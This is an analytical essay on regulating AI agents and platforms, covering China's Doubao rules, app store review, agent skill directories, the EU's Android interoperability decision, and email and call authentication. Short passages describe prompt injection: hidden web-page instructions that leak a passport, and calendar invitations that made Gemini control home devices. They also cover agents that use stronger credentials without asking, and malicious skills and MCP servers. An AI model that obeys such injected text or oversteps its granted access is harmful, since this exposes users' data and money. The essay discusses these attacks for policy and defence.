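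ByteDance withdrew the agent from financial apps on 6 December, according to 杨's article on the trade site DoNews, *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口* (2026). It also restricted the agent's use in games and in apps that pay rewards. TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025) reports that a source familiar with the matter denied Chinese media claims that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives. On the public evidence, rival companies restrained the agent before any regulator did.

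### From blocking to permission

An industry guideline from December 2025 introduced "double authorisation", under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the app, and must identify itself. On 30 April 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court issued an interim order in what 杨 calls the first unfair-competition case over an AI agent. He thinks the order endorsed double authorisation, but it was only temporary, and other courts may decide differently.

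In August, the Payment and Clearing Association introduced a "know your agent" pact for the payments industry, and a new financial standard bars agents from operating a bank app's screens without the bank's authorisation.

Ma (2026) reports in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* that ByteDance released a consumer version of Doubao on 14 September, with the phone-operating function still in beta. The company also published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol, which lets developers allow or refuse the agent by app, page and action. Developers had 30 days to respond, after which ByteDance would treat silence as consent, though they could still refuse later.

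By the end of that period, 151 apps had refused. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) counts 65 affiliated with Tencent and 23 with Alibaba, together 58% of the list. China's three largest telecom operators refused too, as did the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi. ByteDance updates the list every Wednesday but does not publish the apps' reasons.

The protocol lets developers refuse the agent more easily than by logging out their own customers, but 杨 reports two objections. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, doubts that the notice reached every small developer, and asks who would compensate a developer for losses suffered before it noticed the agent and refused it. Sui Gang, a security specialist, points out that under the protocol, whether limits on particular actions are enforced depends on the software version.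 An app might therefore allow Doubao to compare prices but forbid it to place orders, with no guarantee that the phone would block an order.

MIIT appears to have reversed ByteDance's default on 6 November 2026. Its notice on phones and other devices with built-in agents requires app stores to encourage developers to declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may use their apps. If a developer hasn't consented, an agent may not "forcibly" call the app. How far this restricts agents depends on whether the ministry counts simulated taps as a forcible call.

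In 2021, the same ministry told Tencent to let its users open rivals' links. Under the new notice, Tencent can keep rivals' agents out of WeChat by declining to sign. There is reason to treat agents differently from links, because an agent on someone's phone can read private chats and spend money, while a link only opens a page. But the notice makes supervision depend on the commercial choices of the companies that control the apps.

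### How the 2026 rules divide the work

The November notice was the most specific of several measures on agents. On 8 May, the CAC, MIIT and China's economic planning agency had issued a general policy, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates in full. The policy calls for separating decisions that only the user may make from those that need the user's authorisation and those an agent may make alone. Users must keep the final say. Agents in sensitive sectors would face filing, testing and recalls, while oversight of agents for entertainment or office work would rely more on self-assessment and supervision by platforms.

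Much of the policy is a plan for later rules. For example, it proposes to "explore" a registration platform for agents and ways to make their behaviour traceable with blockchains. China also published seven national standards for connecting agents in the first half of the year, on subjects such as identity codes, discovery and tool use. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes the codes as identity cards for agents.

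The November notice applies to phones, tablets and wearables with a preinstalled agent. The table draws on 李 (2026), *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (Shanghai Securities News), and 每日经济新闻 (2026), *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Agent developer | Test the agent with each type of device and operating system; publish the supported models |
| Device maker | Pass network-access tests and a fraud-risk assessment; report major changes; file a plan before upgrading agents on devices already in use |
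| App developer | Declare with an electronic signature whether agents may use the app |
| App store | Offer only agent versions that suit the device; make developers correct unsafe ones, or remove them |

Agents on these devices should also have a unique identity code based on the national standards. If Doubao books the wrong flight, the code could show the airline which agent placed the order, but not whether the passenger approved it. On the day MIIT published the notice, the China Industrial Internet Research Institute warned of agents that find and use more powerful credentials without asking the user. 东方财富网 quotes the institute as saying that this leaves no approval record.

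The upgrade rule addresses agents that change after passing their tests. A device maker has to file a plan with MIIT, report after the upgrade and wait for an expert assessment before formally offering the new version to users. This could help the ministry catch a dangerous change, but it could also delay an urgent security fix. An agent's developer can also change its behavior without upgrading the phone, by replacing the model on the developer's own servers. The rule will be far weaker if the ministry doesn't count such replacements as upgrades.

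China's notice divides duties among four kinds of company instead of making one super-app responsible for all of them, and a harmed user may still have to find out which company failed. The duty to file an upgrade plan also doesn't require a company to refund a plane ticket.

Some agents don't go through a phone maker or an app store. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that when the self-hosted agent OpenClaw became popular in China, the authorities restricted its use in banks, government agencies and state-owned companies. Officials can readily enforce such a rule in organisations the state owns or supervises, but it does little to control people who run OpenClaw on their laptops at home.

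### A feature disappears, and its records with it

ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both closed their personalised agents on 15 July 2026, the day separate rules on humanlike AI took effect. Many of these agents were chat companions, and some users objected to losing them. The timing suggests that the rules prompted the closures, but Doubao attributed its closure to a "product adjustment". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry observer who said the companies may also have wanted to spend less on features that earned little.

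Doubao let users view and export their conversations until 15 October, after which it planned to delete all the data permanently. Deletion protects privacy but could destroy evidence. If a parent discovered in November that one of these agents had harmed a child, the records might survive only if the family had exported them.

### KakaoTalk's outage

On 15 October 2022, a fire broke out at a data centre south of Seoul that housed many of the servers of Kakao, a South Korean technology company. About nine in ten South Koreans used its messaging app, KakaoTalk, which was down for roughly ten hours. Some of Kakao's other services took more than five days to recover. People couldn't call taxis or make payments through Kakao, or use their Kakao accounts to log in to other companies' sites.

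Kakao had copies of its data elsewhere, but government investigators found that the tools for switching to the backup systems were in the data centre that had lost power. Kakao couldn't use the copies while those tools were down.

An outage like this would be especially awkward if one company issued agents' identities and could revoke their permissions. Agents that needed a fresh login would stop. Those already working on outside systems with valid access tokens might carry on, and nobody could revoke the tokens during the outage. Investigators might also have to wait days for the logs.

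That December, South Korea's parliament extended the country's disaster-management rules for telecom networks to large online services and data centres, starting in July 2023. Online services are covered if they have at least 10 million daily users in South Korea or carry at least 2% of the country's internet traffic. They must prepare for disasters and report on how they handle them. The changes should make a long outage less likely, but South Koreans still depend on one company for messages, payments and logins.

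Publicly owned systems can have the same problem. In September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took hundreds of public services offline. A state registry of agents would need working backups as much as Kakao did.

### What depends on the Chinese state

Other countries could copy some of China's methods without copying its political system. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online marketplaces to collect and check traders' identities. Any country could make platforms keep transaction records for three years or test an agent before a phone maker installs it.

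The speed and breadth of Chinese enforcement are harder to separate from the political system. Officials can summon a company and expect results without first persuading an independent court. Journalists and judges have limited freedom to challenge them, which removes delays but also makes mistakes and abuses harder to discover. The fact that Chinese platforms obey quickly is therefore weak evidence that an American or European platform would.

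The state can use the same visibility to find critics as well as fraudsters. WeChat's messages are not end-to-end encrypted, so Tencent can read them. In 2020, researchers at the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto found that WeChat analysed files and images sent between users registered outside China, and used the results to improve its censorship of users registered in China. The users outside China had no obvious way of knowing that their files were being used this way.

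Agents could make this surveillance more revealing. A train operator's records show that a woman bought a ticket to Beijing, but her agent's log may include the instruction "get me there before the protest starts". If one company holds the instruction, the ticket and the payment, an official can connect them with a single request.

In South Korea in 2014, many KakaoTalk users moved to the foreign messaging app Telegram after news that prosecutors had obtained KakaoTalk conversations. One of Kakao's chief executives announced that the company would refuse wiretap warrants, and it did so for about a year before cooperating again. A Chinese company that announced such a refusal would risk its licence, and its users couldn't easily leave for Telegram, which China blocks.

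## App stores: review, removal and the reviewer's conflict of interest

China's notice of November 2026 makes app stores partly responsible for keeping unsafe agents off people's phones. Apple has screened other companies' software since it opened its App Store in 2008, and Google later adopted similar checks for Google Play, its store for Android phones. Both have long had to work out how to supervise programs that somebody else wrote and can change, and any closed platform for agents will have to do the same.

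### From a developer's account to a user's phone

Suppose a developer in Leeds writes an app that photographs receipts and adds them up. The company that owns the store and the phone's operating system can control the app at five points:

- Identity: the developer opens an account, pays a fee and gives her legal name. If she breaks the rules, the company can close the account.
- Review: she submits the app with a description and a privacy policy. Software and human reviewers check it against the store's rules, and they check her later updates too.
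- Permissions: the operating system keeps apps apart and asks the user before one of them opens the camera. On Android, an app can't even ask for someone's contacts unless its developer has declared that permission in a file that Google can read.
- Removal: the company takes the app out of the store. Nobody new can download it, but existing copies keep working.
- Disabling: the company blocks copies that people have already installed.

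Google disables apps through Play Protect, a scanner built into Android that also covers apps from outside Google's store. Apple can stop an app from opening. In one month, it blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or launch apps from illicit sources, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

Reviewers see an app before its release, but the operating system enforces permissions every time the app runs. If a reviewer overlooks code that tries to switch on the microphone, the phone can still block the attempt.

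Governments use these controls too. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 2,045 apps that the company removed at governments' demand, including 1,213 in Russia and 39 in the United States. The American removals were all apps from TikTok's owner ByteDance, which a new law had barred from US app stores. Apple restored them on 13 February 2025 after an executive order. Each removal applied only in the country that demanded it. A store therefore gives a state a quick way to act against a foreign developer, whether that developer is committing fraud or publishing news.

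### What the totals count

The table compares the two stores in 2025. Most of the Google Play figures come from Google's transparency report, as reported in *Google and Apple removed over 2 million apps in 2025* (2026) by Surfshark, which sells privacy software.

| In 2025 | App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before release | 2.09 million submissions | More than 1.75 million apps |
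| Share of submissions rejected | 23% | 8% |
| Apps removed | 166,899 | More than 2 million |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | About 126,000 |
| Developer accounts restored | 499 | More than 12,500 |

Neither company's totals measure how much harm it prevented. Apple counts submissions, and a developer may submit the same app several times. Apple approved about 387,000 submissions after an earlier rejection. It most often rejected submissions under its "performance" rules, which cover crashes and unfinished apps (1.35 million cases). It cited its safety rules in only 151,159 rejections, although some of the fraud and privacy cases fall under other headings. Fraud accounted for 54% of the apps Apple removed, and a clean-up of outdated apps accounted for 43%.

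Even an accurate count of the harmful apps a store rejects doesn't show how many it approved. Suppose one store receives 1,000 harmful apps and rejects 900, while another receives 60 and rejects 30. The first store rejects thirty times as many and catches a larger share, but its customers can download 100 harmful apps, compared with 30 in the second store.

The number of people who installed each app also matters, because one harmful app with ten million users could easily outweigh thousands of removals that hardly anyone noticed. *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025), a study of add-ons for the video-calling service, describes earlier research on more than a million apps that had disappeared from Apple's store. Only about 5% of them had ever ranked among the 1,500 most popular.

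Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. Google's removals roughly halved between 2024 and 2025, while Apple's doubled. Google may have kept more bad apps out of its store, or checked the apps already there less carefully.

The totals also don't show how many removals were wrongful. Developers appealed 26,305 of Apple's removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps. Apple's explanation is that most of these appeals concern illegal or fraudulent apps. That may well be right, but Apple is judging its own decisions. Google restored about one developer account for every ten it closed, which could mean that it made more mistakes than Apple or was more willing to correct them.

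### What reviewers missed

Outside researchers can better estimate a store's error rate by testing apps it has approved. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *The Cost of Convenience*, examined loan apps in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. Some lenders there had copied borrowers' contact lists and sent their friends and families threats or humiliating messages. Google responded by banning loan apps from requesting any of eight permissions, including access to contacts and photos.

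The researchers compared that list with the permissions each app had declared. Of 342 officially approved apps, 147 broke Google's policy. An app might declare a permission without using it, so the researchers also ran flagged apps and checked what data they sent from the phone. Thirty-seven sent sensitive data as soon as the user opened them, before registration.

Google had written the list of banned permissions and could read every app's declarations, so it could have found the violations with a simple comparison. The offending apps had more than 300 million installs between them. Google removed 93 of them after Akanji and colleagues reported their findings.

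Some harmful uses don't appear in any declaration. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tested 155 apps that put one person's face on another person's body. They gave each app four pairs of AI-generated images, each with a clothed person's face and a nude body. Of the apps in Apple's store, 80% produced the nude image without restriction, compared with 59% in Google's. None of the apps described itself as a tool for making nude images, so a reviewer who only read the descriptions would have missed this use.

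Apple's and Google's app stores both ban apps that advertise "undressing" people, but a face-swap app without a nudity filter doesn't necessarily break those rules. The results therefore show a gap in the stores' rules as well as in their inspections. The results cover only apps that let users supply both pictures, so they can't be extended to the stores as a whole. Still, four uploads were enough to find the problem, and Apple or Google could run the same test before approving an app.

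The stores also approved more blatant apps, and sometimes promoted them. In *Broken Promises*, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported dozens of "nudify" apps in January 2026. When it searched again in April for terms such as "undress", it found 46 apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's, and about 40% of them could show women nude or barely clothed. Campaign for Accountability, which runs the project, adds in its *TTP Report* (2026) that both stores carried advertisements for such apps and that their search boxes suggested terms leading to more of them. Apple and Google earn money from those advertisements and take a share of the apps' sales. Stricter review would therefore have cost them revenue, though this doesn't prove that either company tolerated the apps for profit.

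Testing a random sample of approved apps each year, with independent testers choosing the sample, would measure the stores' performance much better than counting rejections. In the EU, both stores count as very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, so approved researchers can request unpublished data from them.

### Agents change after approval

Review works best on a program that stays the same. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 because they had changed after approval, for example from a calculator into a tool for financial fraud. A developer can change an app without submitting an update if the app loads its content from the developer's server.

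Agents and their tools make such changes easier. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email. The first fifteen versions worked as users expected, and a reviewer would have been right to approve any of them. The sixteenth secretly copied every message to an address its developer controlled.

Even a fresh review of every update would miss a new model on the developer's own servers, as with China's upgrade rule.

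An agent can also misbehave without any change to its software, which is a harder problem. Suppose a reviewer approves a travel agent after watching it handle 500 web pages correctly. A month later, the agent opens a hotel's page that contains hidden instructions to email the guest's passport to a stranger. The model follows them, in what security researchers call prompt injection. The reviewer had approved the same code but never saw it handle that page.

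More testing is of limited help. If the agent goes wrong on one page in 10,000, a test on 500 randomly chosen pages has about a 95% chance of finding no failures. Once users send the agent to a million pages a day, it will go wrong about 100 times daily. Attackers can raise that number by finding wording that makes the agent go wrong and putting it on as many pages as they like.

Permissions carry over to agents better than review does, because they limit the damage whatever the cause. If a travel-booking agent can't open the folder containing the user's passport, hidden instructions in the text it reads can't make it send the passport. A wallet that asks the user to confirm every payment over £50 will still ask when an attacker has taken over the agent's reasoning. But people want agents because they can do many things at once, and an assistant that may read all of someone's email and send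 replies already has the permissions it needs to leak a secret.

Identity checks and removal also carry over to agents. But removing an agent from a store doesn't stop it from running on people's own machines unless the store also controls the operating system.

### Curated directories and open collections

Companies that sell AI assistants have begun to run their own app stores. OpenAI opened its directory of ChatGPT apps to outside developers in December 2025. Most of these apps are MCP servers, some with a visual interface. OpenAI's staff review each app, and under the rules at launch, developers had to resubmit an app to change a tool's name or description. That rule prevents an approved weather tool from being renamed "transfer money" without another review, but the server behind the tool can still return different text later, including instructions aimed at the model.

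ClawHub, the main collection of add-ons for the self-hosted agent OpenClaw, began with far fewer checks. Its add-ons, called skills, are folders of written instructions for the agent, sometimes with small programs. At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish one.

Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the end of January 2026 and found that 341 (about 12%) were malicious. Nearly all belonged to a single campaign. Many were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or YouTube downloaders. Their instructions told the user to install an extra program first, and on a Mac that program stole passwords and other data. The skill's folder might contain no harmful code, because the instructions sent the user elsewhere to download the program.

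ClawHub's maintainers responded within days. They let users report skills, set ClawHub to hide any skill that received several reports, and began to check every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service that Google owns. ClawHub blocks skills that VirusTotal judges malicious and puts a warning on suspicious ones. It also rescans skills daily, which could catch one that turns harmful after publication. The maintainers acknowledged that a cleverly worded instruction might still get past the scanner.

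The official MCP Registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, only lists MCP servers and where to find them. It doesn't store their code. To publish under a company's name, a publisher has to prove control of the company's web domain, while an individual can publish with a GitHub account. So if a parts catalogue is listed under a brake manufacturer's name, someone who controls the manufacturer's domain published the entry.

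The registry doesn't check whether its listings are truthful or the listed software is safe. It leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to other directories that build on its list. Its moderators can delete an entry for malware or impersonation, but the listed server keeps running for everyone who has already connected to it.

Google is similarly separating identity checks from app review on Android. It plans to verify the identity of developers who distribute apps outside Google Play, without requiring their apps to go through the store's full review. The requirements will be lighter for students and hobbyists who share an app with only a few devices.

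An open collection can still be checked, as ClawHub's change of policy shows, and several companies can inspect the same published skill. Koi could scan the entire collection without permission. Scanning ChatGPT's directory would be harder for outsiders, because the code of most apps runs on developers' private servers. A curated directory probably protects a careless user better, since someone has at least looked at each app, but its owner has a reason to judge some apps less favourably than others.

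### When the reviewer sells a rival product

Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI all offer their own assistants and also decide whether competitors can reach their users. Amazon, which also sells a shopping assistant, has blocked Meta's agent Muse. Such a company can have a sound reason to exclude a dangerous rival, but it can also give that reason for excluding a popular rival that isn't dangerous.

In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business messaging tools to bar companies whose main product was a general AI assistant, starting on 15 January 2026. An airline could still run a chatbot to answer passengers' questions. OpenAI and Microsoft had to withdraw ChatGPT and Copilot from WhatsApp, while Meta AI stayed. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

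Meta argued that it had built the tools for customer service and that general chatbots put a heavy load on its systems. The concern about load has some basis, because a chatbot may exchange far more messages than an airline does, but Meta could have addressed it with a traffic limit for everyone.

Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the exclusion while it investigated. Authorities can issue such temporary orders, called interim measures, before they have proved a breach if waiting could cause serious and lasting harm to competition. The European Commission opened its own case that month, set out its objections in February 2026 and later imposed interim measures too. Both authorities relied on general competition law.

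In March, Meta offered to readmit rivals in Europe if they paid a fee for each message. Meta AI doesn't have to pay an outside company for access. A fee can exclude competitors almost as effectively as a ban. At a hypothetical €0.05 per message, an assistant that sends 20 replies a day would cost its maker €30 a month per user, which is more than many people pay for a subscription.

France's competition authority began an inquiry into conversational agents in January 2026 and issued an opinion on agents in July. The inquiry's subjects included advertising in chatbots, how companies build assistants into their existing services, and agents that shop for their users.

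In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that the conflict of interest goes beyond excluding rivals. A dominant platform's agent could watch its user more closely than an ordinary app could, steer her towards the platform's own services and make it harder for her to leave. They want people to have "agent advocates" instead, which act for the user and under her control. This would require public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, open standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting such agents out.

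Their argument is strong where the platform's interests conflict with the user's. If a shopping agent earns a commission on every sale, the company that owns it has a reason to let it choose the more expensive kettle, and a reviewer who works for the same company may not object. But an agent can be loyal to its user and still harm other people, as the one that sold non-existent festival tickets did. Someone would still need to check an agent advocate for malware, record who runs it and stop it when it harms others. The reasons for not giving that job to a competitor don't establish who should do it.

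### The EU orders Google to open Android

The EU has tried to limit this conflict of interest on phones. Its Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes extra duties on large platforms designated as gatekeepers, including Google's parent company, Alphabet. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must let other companies' services work, free of charge, with the same operating system features that its own services use. It may take measures to protect the system's integrity if they are strictly necessary and proportionate.

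Gemini, Google's assistant, has had privileges on Android that its competitors lack. Scott Morton (2026) describes several in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. "Hey Google" works through a dedicated low-power chip that listens constantly, which other assistants can't use. Only the phone's default assistant can use the tool for searching data across apps, and Android allows only one default. Google has also reserved for Gemini the functions that let an assistant operate other apps.

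The European Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what Google must do, published draft measures in April and adopted its decision on 16 July. The decision is binding, but proceedings of this type can't lead to a fine (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). To fine Google for disobeying, the Commission would have to open a separate investigation.

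The decision covers 11 features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts into four groups. Google may require certification before it opens five of the features to a rival.

| Purpose | Feature | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button | No |
| | Wake words, such as "Hey Google" | No |
| Understanding the situation | Data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
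| | Suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Taking action | Tasks that apps offer to assistants | Yes |
| | Screen automation, which imitates a user's taps | Yes |
| | Phone settings | Yes |
| Using the phone's resources | AI models that come with Android | No |
| | The rival's own AI models | No |
| | Running in the background | No |

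Google must provide most of this in Android 18, and no later than 1 August 2027. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. A rival assistant doesn't have to be the phone's default to use the features, and the user must be able to decide which assistants get access.

Screen automation is close to what ByteDance's Doubao does in China. The Chinese notice requires an app's developer to consent before an agent operates it. In the Commission's text, developers can choose which structured tasks, such as "send a message", their apps offer, but for screen automation it specifies the user's consent and doesn't mention the developer's. A European bank that wants to keep assistants out of its app may therefore have to rely on its own security controls.

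### The security objection and the safeguards

An assistant with these powers could do a great deal of damage. For example, it might follow instructions on a web page to read a bank balance on the screen, open a messaging app and send the figure to a stranger. In a response to the draft measures, Apple (2026) warned that voice activation could capture audio by accident or without permission. It also objected to the access rivals would get to data, apps and system functions, and argued that parts of the draft conflicted with EU cybersecurity law.

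Google has made a similar case in its appeal to the EU's General Court, arguing that the orders would weaken privacy and expose Europeans to security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google also considers Android already open to other services.

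Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, because Google would lose Gemini's privileges and the same article of the Digital Markets Act applies to Apple's iPhones. Their evidence therefore needs close examination, but their interest doesn't disprove the risk.

Scott Morton's case for the measures is mainly about competition. Most people carry one phone, so even a better assistant can't win them over if it doesn't work properly on that phone. She argues that AI markets could quickly tip towards one company, and that years of litigation over Google's search business came too late to restore competition there. She also warns that a platform can defeat a formal right of access with repeated warnings and permission screens.

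None of this shows that a rival assistant would be safe. A more direct reply is that Gemini has the same weakness. In 2025, Israeli researchers hid instructions in calendar invitations and got Gemini to operate lights, shutters and a boiler in a test home. If screen automation is too dangerous for any assistant that can be fooled this way, Google's ownership of Gemini doesn't solve the problem. Still, ten assistants give attackers ten products to study, and some will come from companies with much smaller security teams than Google's.

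The Commission's answer is certification, which both Google and independent bodies will be able to grant to assistants. Google may set privacy, security and integrity conditions for the five restricted features, provided that they are objective and apply equally to everyone, but it can't add commercial demands. It must publish a draft of the conditions by 1 February 2027 and the final version by 1 May, and each application must get an answer within four weeks.

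Those bodies may not be independent of Google. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's actions could cause immediate harm to users. The decision doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be.

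The power to suspend an app is useful in an emergency. If a rival assistant began emptying bank accounts, few people would want Google to wait for a court before suspending it. But a mistaken or self-interested suspension could send the rival's customers to Gemini, and they might not come back when the suspension ended.

Some of the conditions are also vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened" against the main risks of agents, but the decision sets no test that an outsider could repeat. Wolters Kluwer contrasts this decision with the Commission's earlier one on Apple's devices, which held that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from access. The Commission may have decided differently here because it considers an agent that operates other apps riskier than a pair of headphones. That would be a reason for different rules, but the choice of Google as the main examiner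 still needs defending.

The certification list also leaves a security gap because it omits live input from the microphone, camera and screen, even though accidental recording was one of Apple's main objections. Rivals will get that input under the same consent rules as Google, and data protection law will apply to how they use it. For this feature, Google can still take strictly necessary measures to protect the system, but it can't require rivals to be certified first.

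Outsiders will learn less about how Google carries out the decision than they would have under the April draft. The draft required Google to supply a public version of every progress report, but the final decision requires one only for the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. The Commission also dropped several requirements for specific programming interfaces, which a rival could have tested by calling them and comparing the results with Google's documentation. The Commission will depend more on its own staff to find out whether Gemini still gets better treatment.

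Google's appeal doesn't automatically suspend the decision. Unless the court suspends it, Google must publish its draft conditions for certifying its competitors within the next two months.

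## Enforcement on open networks: email, telephone calls and domain names

Rival assistants may need a certificate to use some of Android's features, but nobody needs one to send email. Anyone with a computer and a domain name can run a mail server, and thousands of companies can pass calls to American phones. Supporters of open protocols for agents can point to these networks as evidence that a system without an owner can still deal with fraud. The comparison helps them only if four things are true:

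1. Engineers can add identity to a network that began without it.
2. Enough participants adopt it.
3. The others can exclude those who refuse.
4. The trail ends at somebody within an authority's reach.

### How a receiver checks an email's domain

Email's original rules let a sender put any address in the "From" line, just as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope. Suppose a fraudster sends invoices that appear to come from a garage chain at brakes.example. Three later standards help the recipient's mail company spot the forgery:

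- SPF (Sender Policy Framework): the garage publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiver checks whether the server that delivered the message is on the list.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the garage's server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature against a public key that the garage has published.
- DMARC: the receiver checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. The garage also publishes a policy for messages that fail, which can ask receivers to do nothing, treat the message as suspicious or reject it.

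DMARC closes a gap in the other two. SPF checks a return address that readers don't normally see, so the fraudster could pass the check with his own domain while showing the reader the garage's.

All three standards existed by 2012, but many senders ignored them because their mail arrived anyway. That changed when the largest receivers began to require authentication. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 75% after the company first required some form of authentication. Google and Yahoo then announced stricter rules for bulk senders, starting in February 2024. Bulk senders must authenticate their mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Gmail applies the rules to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to its accounts, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

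According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, 2.5 million domains newly adopted authentication or a DMARC policy in the first 60 days of 2024. Valimail sells email authentication, but it also reports Google's own results for 2024. Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages, a 65% drop, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Google enforced the rules gradually and stepped up temporary and permanent rejections of noncompliant mail in November 2025.

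These figures are good evidence for the first two premises, but they measure compliance, so a fraudster who sets up SPF and DKIM correctly improves them. The required minimum is also low, since Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", with which a domain owner asks receivers to do nothing about forgeries.

### A verified domain and an honest sender

The same fraudster can register brakes-refunds.example for a few pounds, publish a list of servers and sign every message, so that his mail passes all three checks. The receiver then knows which domain sent the invoice, but not whether anybody owes the money.

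A verified domain still helps, because the receiver can keep a record of the mail sent from it. If recipients report more than 0.3% of a bulk sender's messages as spam, Google withholds help with delivery problems. A bad record does more harm to a bank that has used one domain for 20 years than to a fraudster who can abandon his after a few days.

Cutting off a company that serves many spammers can work faster. On 11 November 2008, two internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose customers controlled huge networks of hijacked computers. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once, then recovered within months as the spammers found other hosts.

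Email satisfies the fourth premise less well. Each server adds a line to a message's header showing where the message came from, but a dishonest server can forge the earlier lines. Mail companies have no general duty to help one another trace a message, so an investigator usually needs a separate legal order for each company's records.

### Signing the caller's number

Caller ID was also easy to fake, especially after internet calling made it cheap to start a phone company. In 2019 the US Congress passed the TRACED Act, which led the country's telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to require a signing system called STIR/SHAKEN.

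The caller's carrier creates a signed record of the number and sends it with the call. The recipient's carrier checks the record with a public key. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains that the record names the carrier that signed it and includes a grade, called an attestation. An A means that the carrier knows its customer and that the customer may use the number. A B means that the carrier knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that the customer may use the number. A C means little more than that the carrier passed the call on. A carrier needs a certificate to sign these records. The certificate expires, and the carrier can renew it only while it remains authorised.

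On average, the grades are informative. In August 2026, 1.6% of calls with an A were robocalls (automated or recorded calls), compared with 7.8% of calls with a C, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which draws on calls to customers of the company's call-security software. But carriers grade their own calls, and the grades are least reliable for the carriers with the highest share of robocalls. The ten signers with the highest share gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed that month. The equivalent figure in June was 97.4%, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* (2026).

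A false grade can still lead investigators to a carrier. Commsrisk, a site critical of the system, argues that officials began describing tracing as the system's purpose only after it had failed to show people which calls were safe. Some phones had displayed green ticks. But TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* notes that the technical standard's aims include identifying a call's authorised originator.

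### Following a call from carrier to carrier

Suppose a man gets a recorded call from someone pretending to be his bank. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies that the FCC has put in charge of tracing, asks his carrier who delivered the call. The carrier looks it up and enters the name in a shared online portal. The group then asks the named company the same question, and continues back through each earlier company until it reaches the carrier whose customer made the call or can't trace it any further.

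The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) states that investigators tracing a call at first needed a separate subpoena for each company that carried the call. Since January 2024, carriers have had to answer a trace request within 24 hours. Bercu (2025), director of the Industry Traceback Group, told Congress that the TRACED Act turned a voluntary industry effort into a formal partnership with the government.

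The Industry Traceback Group (2025) traced 3,606 suspected illegal robocalls and 1,408 live scam calls in 2024. Each trace may represent millions of similar calls. The robocall traces crossed an average of 4.9 links, so a typical trace would take about five days if every carrier took the full 24 hours. The group's letter to the FCC doesn't include the actual time or the share of traces that reached the caller, but it reports that the originating carrier warned or cut off the caller in 69% of completed traces, down from 84% in 2023. The traces identified 714 carriers, and 77 carriers failed to answer three or more requests.

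One case gives some idea of how long enforcement takes. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The caller ID showed the number of a local political figure who had nothing to do with the calls, yet Lingo Telecom had signed them with an A-level attestation. The FCC sent Lingo a formal notice 16 days after the calls. In May it proposed a $6 million fine for Steve Kramer, the consultant behind them, and in September it imposed the fine.

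### Fines and blocked carriers

Kramer didn't pay, and in December 2024 the FCC referred the debt to the Justice Department. The FCC acknowledged that neither it nor the department collected any fines or penalties under the main robocall law that year. Lingo, which had an established business to protect, settled a separate case over its signatures for $1 million.

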